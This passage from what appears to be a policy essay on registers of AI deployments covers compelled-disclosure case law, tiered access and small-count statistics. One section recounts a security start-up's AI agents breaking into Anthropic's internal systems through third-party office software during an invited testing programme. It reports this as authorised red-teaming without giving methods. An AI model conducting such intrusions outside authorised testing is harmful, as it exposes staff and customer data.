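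Officials sometimes reveal more than a register would. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed official disclosed that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on a testing exercise, and that the model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems. A register entry would have listed the agencies and the purpose of the work, but not the result.

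### The intrusion at Anthropic

Providers keep customer records whether or not they publish them, and attackers can steal those records. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents were working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

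Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's agents had entered a limited set of systems. Those systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting. The agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude or the model itself. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days attacking its own software without success, which makes Cathedral's claim to have broken in within 12 hours less impressive.

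Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and failing to disclose everything it did, while Cathedral says it kept its access to the minimum. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Post that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had found no sign of anyone else using the same weaknesses (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

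Even by Anthropic's account, outsiders reached unpublished customer details through ordinary office software. The theft of Clearview AI's customer list had already shown that this can happen. The alternative to a public register is therefore secrecy that sometimes fails, and may fail without the customers knowing.

The intrusion is a reason for caution about confidential registers. Thieves gain nothing by stealing a list that is already public, but a regulator's register of secret deployments would be a very attractive target. Such a register should hold as little as possible, and officials could keep the most sensitive entries on a separate system. The intrusion doesn't show that publication is harmless, though, because a security firm holding a few contact details does less damage than a complete list that every criminal can read.

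### Compelled speech in the United States

In the United States, companies that object to publication can also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make them speak. Courts give the government more leeway when it requires businesses to disclose commercial facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not too burdensome.

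The conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, shows a limit to that leniency. In 2010 Congress required companies to find out whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some companies that could not rule this out had to tell the securities regulator, and state on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

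A federal appeals court in Washington struck down that statement in April 2014 because it forced a company to "confess blood on its hands", and upheld its decision in August 2015. The judges held that the lenient *Zauderer* test covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale, and that the government had not shown that the statement would reduce violence. They left the rest of the rule in place, so companies still have to investigate their minerals and file reports.

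In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation, because companies would have to take positions on contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce that requirement, though companies must still publish their terms of service.

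In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court considered a law that made online services assess how they might expose children to harmful material and give the assessment to the state on request. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still found the requirement probably unconstitutional. Legislators therefore can't assume that keeping a register confidential would make it constitutional.

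An AI developer has brought a similar challenge. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and a federal judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026. There seems to be no ruling yet on a duty to name the organisations that deploy AI, but the earlier cases suggest how to write one. Consider two versions:

- Providers shall identify deployments that endanger people's rights and explain how they prevent the harm.
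- Providers shall report each public body that buys access to a model, the model's name, the start date and the purpose the customer stated.

The second is much more likely to survive a court challenge. It requires the provider to disclose facts it has on file, including the purpose as the customer stated it, without accusing its customers or judging their conduct. Since a court might still apply a stricter test than *Zauderer*, legislators should choose an aim that the register serves directly, such as warning agencies about a faulty model, and collect evidence that the register achieves it.

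A law that makes public bodies disclose their own systems is legally safer still. When a welfare agency publishes the name of its software supplier, the government is speaking for itself rather than requiring a company to speak. The government could also make publication a condition of its contracts, though courts limit conditions that have little to do with the purchase.

### Delay, exemptions and tiered access

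Even a register that courts uphold will have some entries that are too sensitive to publish in full. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem for models that developers use internally, for example to write code for the next model. The developer is also the deployer in these cases, so no customer's confidentiality is at stake, but many of the risks of disclosure are similar. Publishing how a company uses its models could reveal its methods to rivals, and describing its safeguards could help attackers get round them.

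They propose publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels. In the welfare example, the agency could safely publish that it uses a model to select claims for investigation. It should not publicly disclose that the tool treats a recent change of address as a warning sign, because fraudsters would stop reporting their moves. A regulator would need to know this, and so would the claimant's lawyer in an appeal.

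Charnock and colleagues concede that regulators may still find a company's practices alarming when it reports them confidentially. Confidentiality should not prevent this, since embarrassment is not a security risk. They also warn that a company may examine its own practices less closely if it has to publish what it finds. For now, they would let developers decide what to publish and what to report privately. That would work badly for customer lists, because a provider that didn't want to publish its customers' names could call them all sensitive.

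Delay is the simplest protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for facts that would reveal a developer's strategy, and it would also protect a supermarket chain's unannounced product or an army's current operation. It does much less against the fraudster with the hidden sentence, because an agency that has used a model for three years still depends on it when its entry appears after a six-month delay. Delay also makes entries less useful to affected people. The claimant waited eleven weeks for her money, so an entry published after six months would have come too late to help her.

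Legislators could exempt some deployments entirely, but they should require the register to publish the number of exemptions. San Francisco's sheriff and district attorney exempted 48 surveillance technologies between them, and it took an audit to add them up. A published count, with the legal ground for each exemption, would let outsiders notice if the number rises sharply. An independent body should approve each exemption, and exemptions should expire unless the deployer reapplies.

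Under tiered access, the public could see the deployer and the purpose, approved researchers could also search by model, and regulators could read everything. The EU's closed register section for police and border systems is a restricted tier of this kind, although it holds less information than the public section. Experience with ownership registers suggests two rules for researchers' access. Researchers should be able to search the whole register, because otherwise they can only confirm what they already suspect. Deployers should not learn who has looked them up. The preamble to the 2018 directive suggested that governments might give owners the identity of anyone who had asked about them, which could warn a suspect that a journalist was investigating.

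### Two defence customers in a small country

Publishers of statistics often protect the organisations in a table by setting a minimum cell size, the smallest count they will publish. Suppose a provider reports how many public bodies in a small country use its model. The country has only two defence bodies, the ministry and the military intelligence service, and both use the model.

| Sector | Bodies in the country | Exact figures | Figures below five hidden | Defence and police merged |
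| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | 2 | 2 | Hidden | 6 together with police |
| Police | 9 | 4 | Hidden | 6 together with defence |
| Health | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Education | 60 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 101 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The exact figures identify both defence customers without naming them, because anyone can look up that the country has only two defence bodies. Hiding the small figures doesn't prevent this. A reader can subtract 9 and 12 from the total of 27 to find that defence and police have six customers between them. Police have at most four, since the provider would have printed a larger number, so defence must have at least two, which means both defence bodies are customers.

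Merging the two rows solves this, because all six customers could be police forces. But readers can no longer tell whether the armed forces use the model. If both defence bodies cancelled their contracts and two more police forces signed up, the published figure would still be six.

The provider could instead publish combined figures for defence customers in several neighbouring countries. Readers would then see how fast military use was growing in the region, but a member of parliament would not know whether to question her own defence minister about it. For that, the provider would have to give the exact figures to a parliamentary committee that could read them in private.
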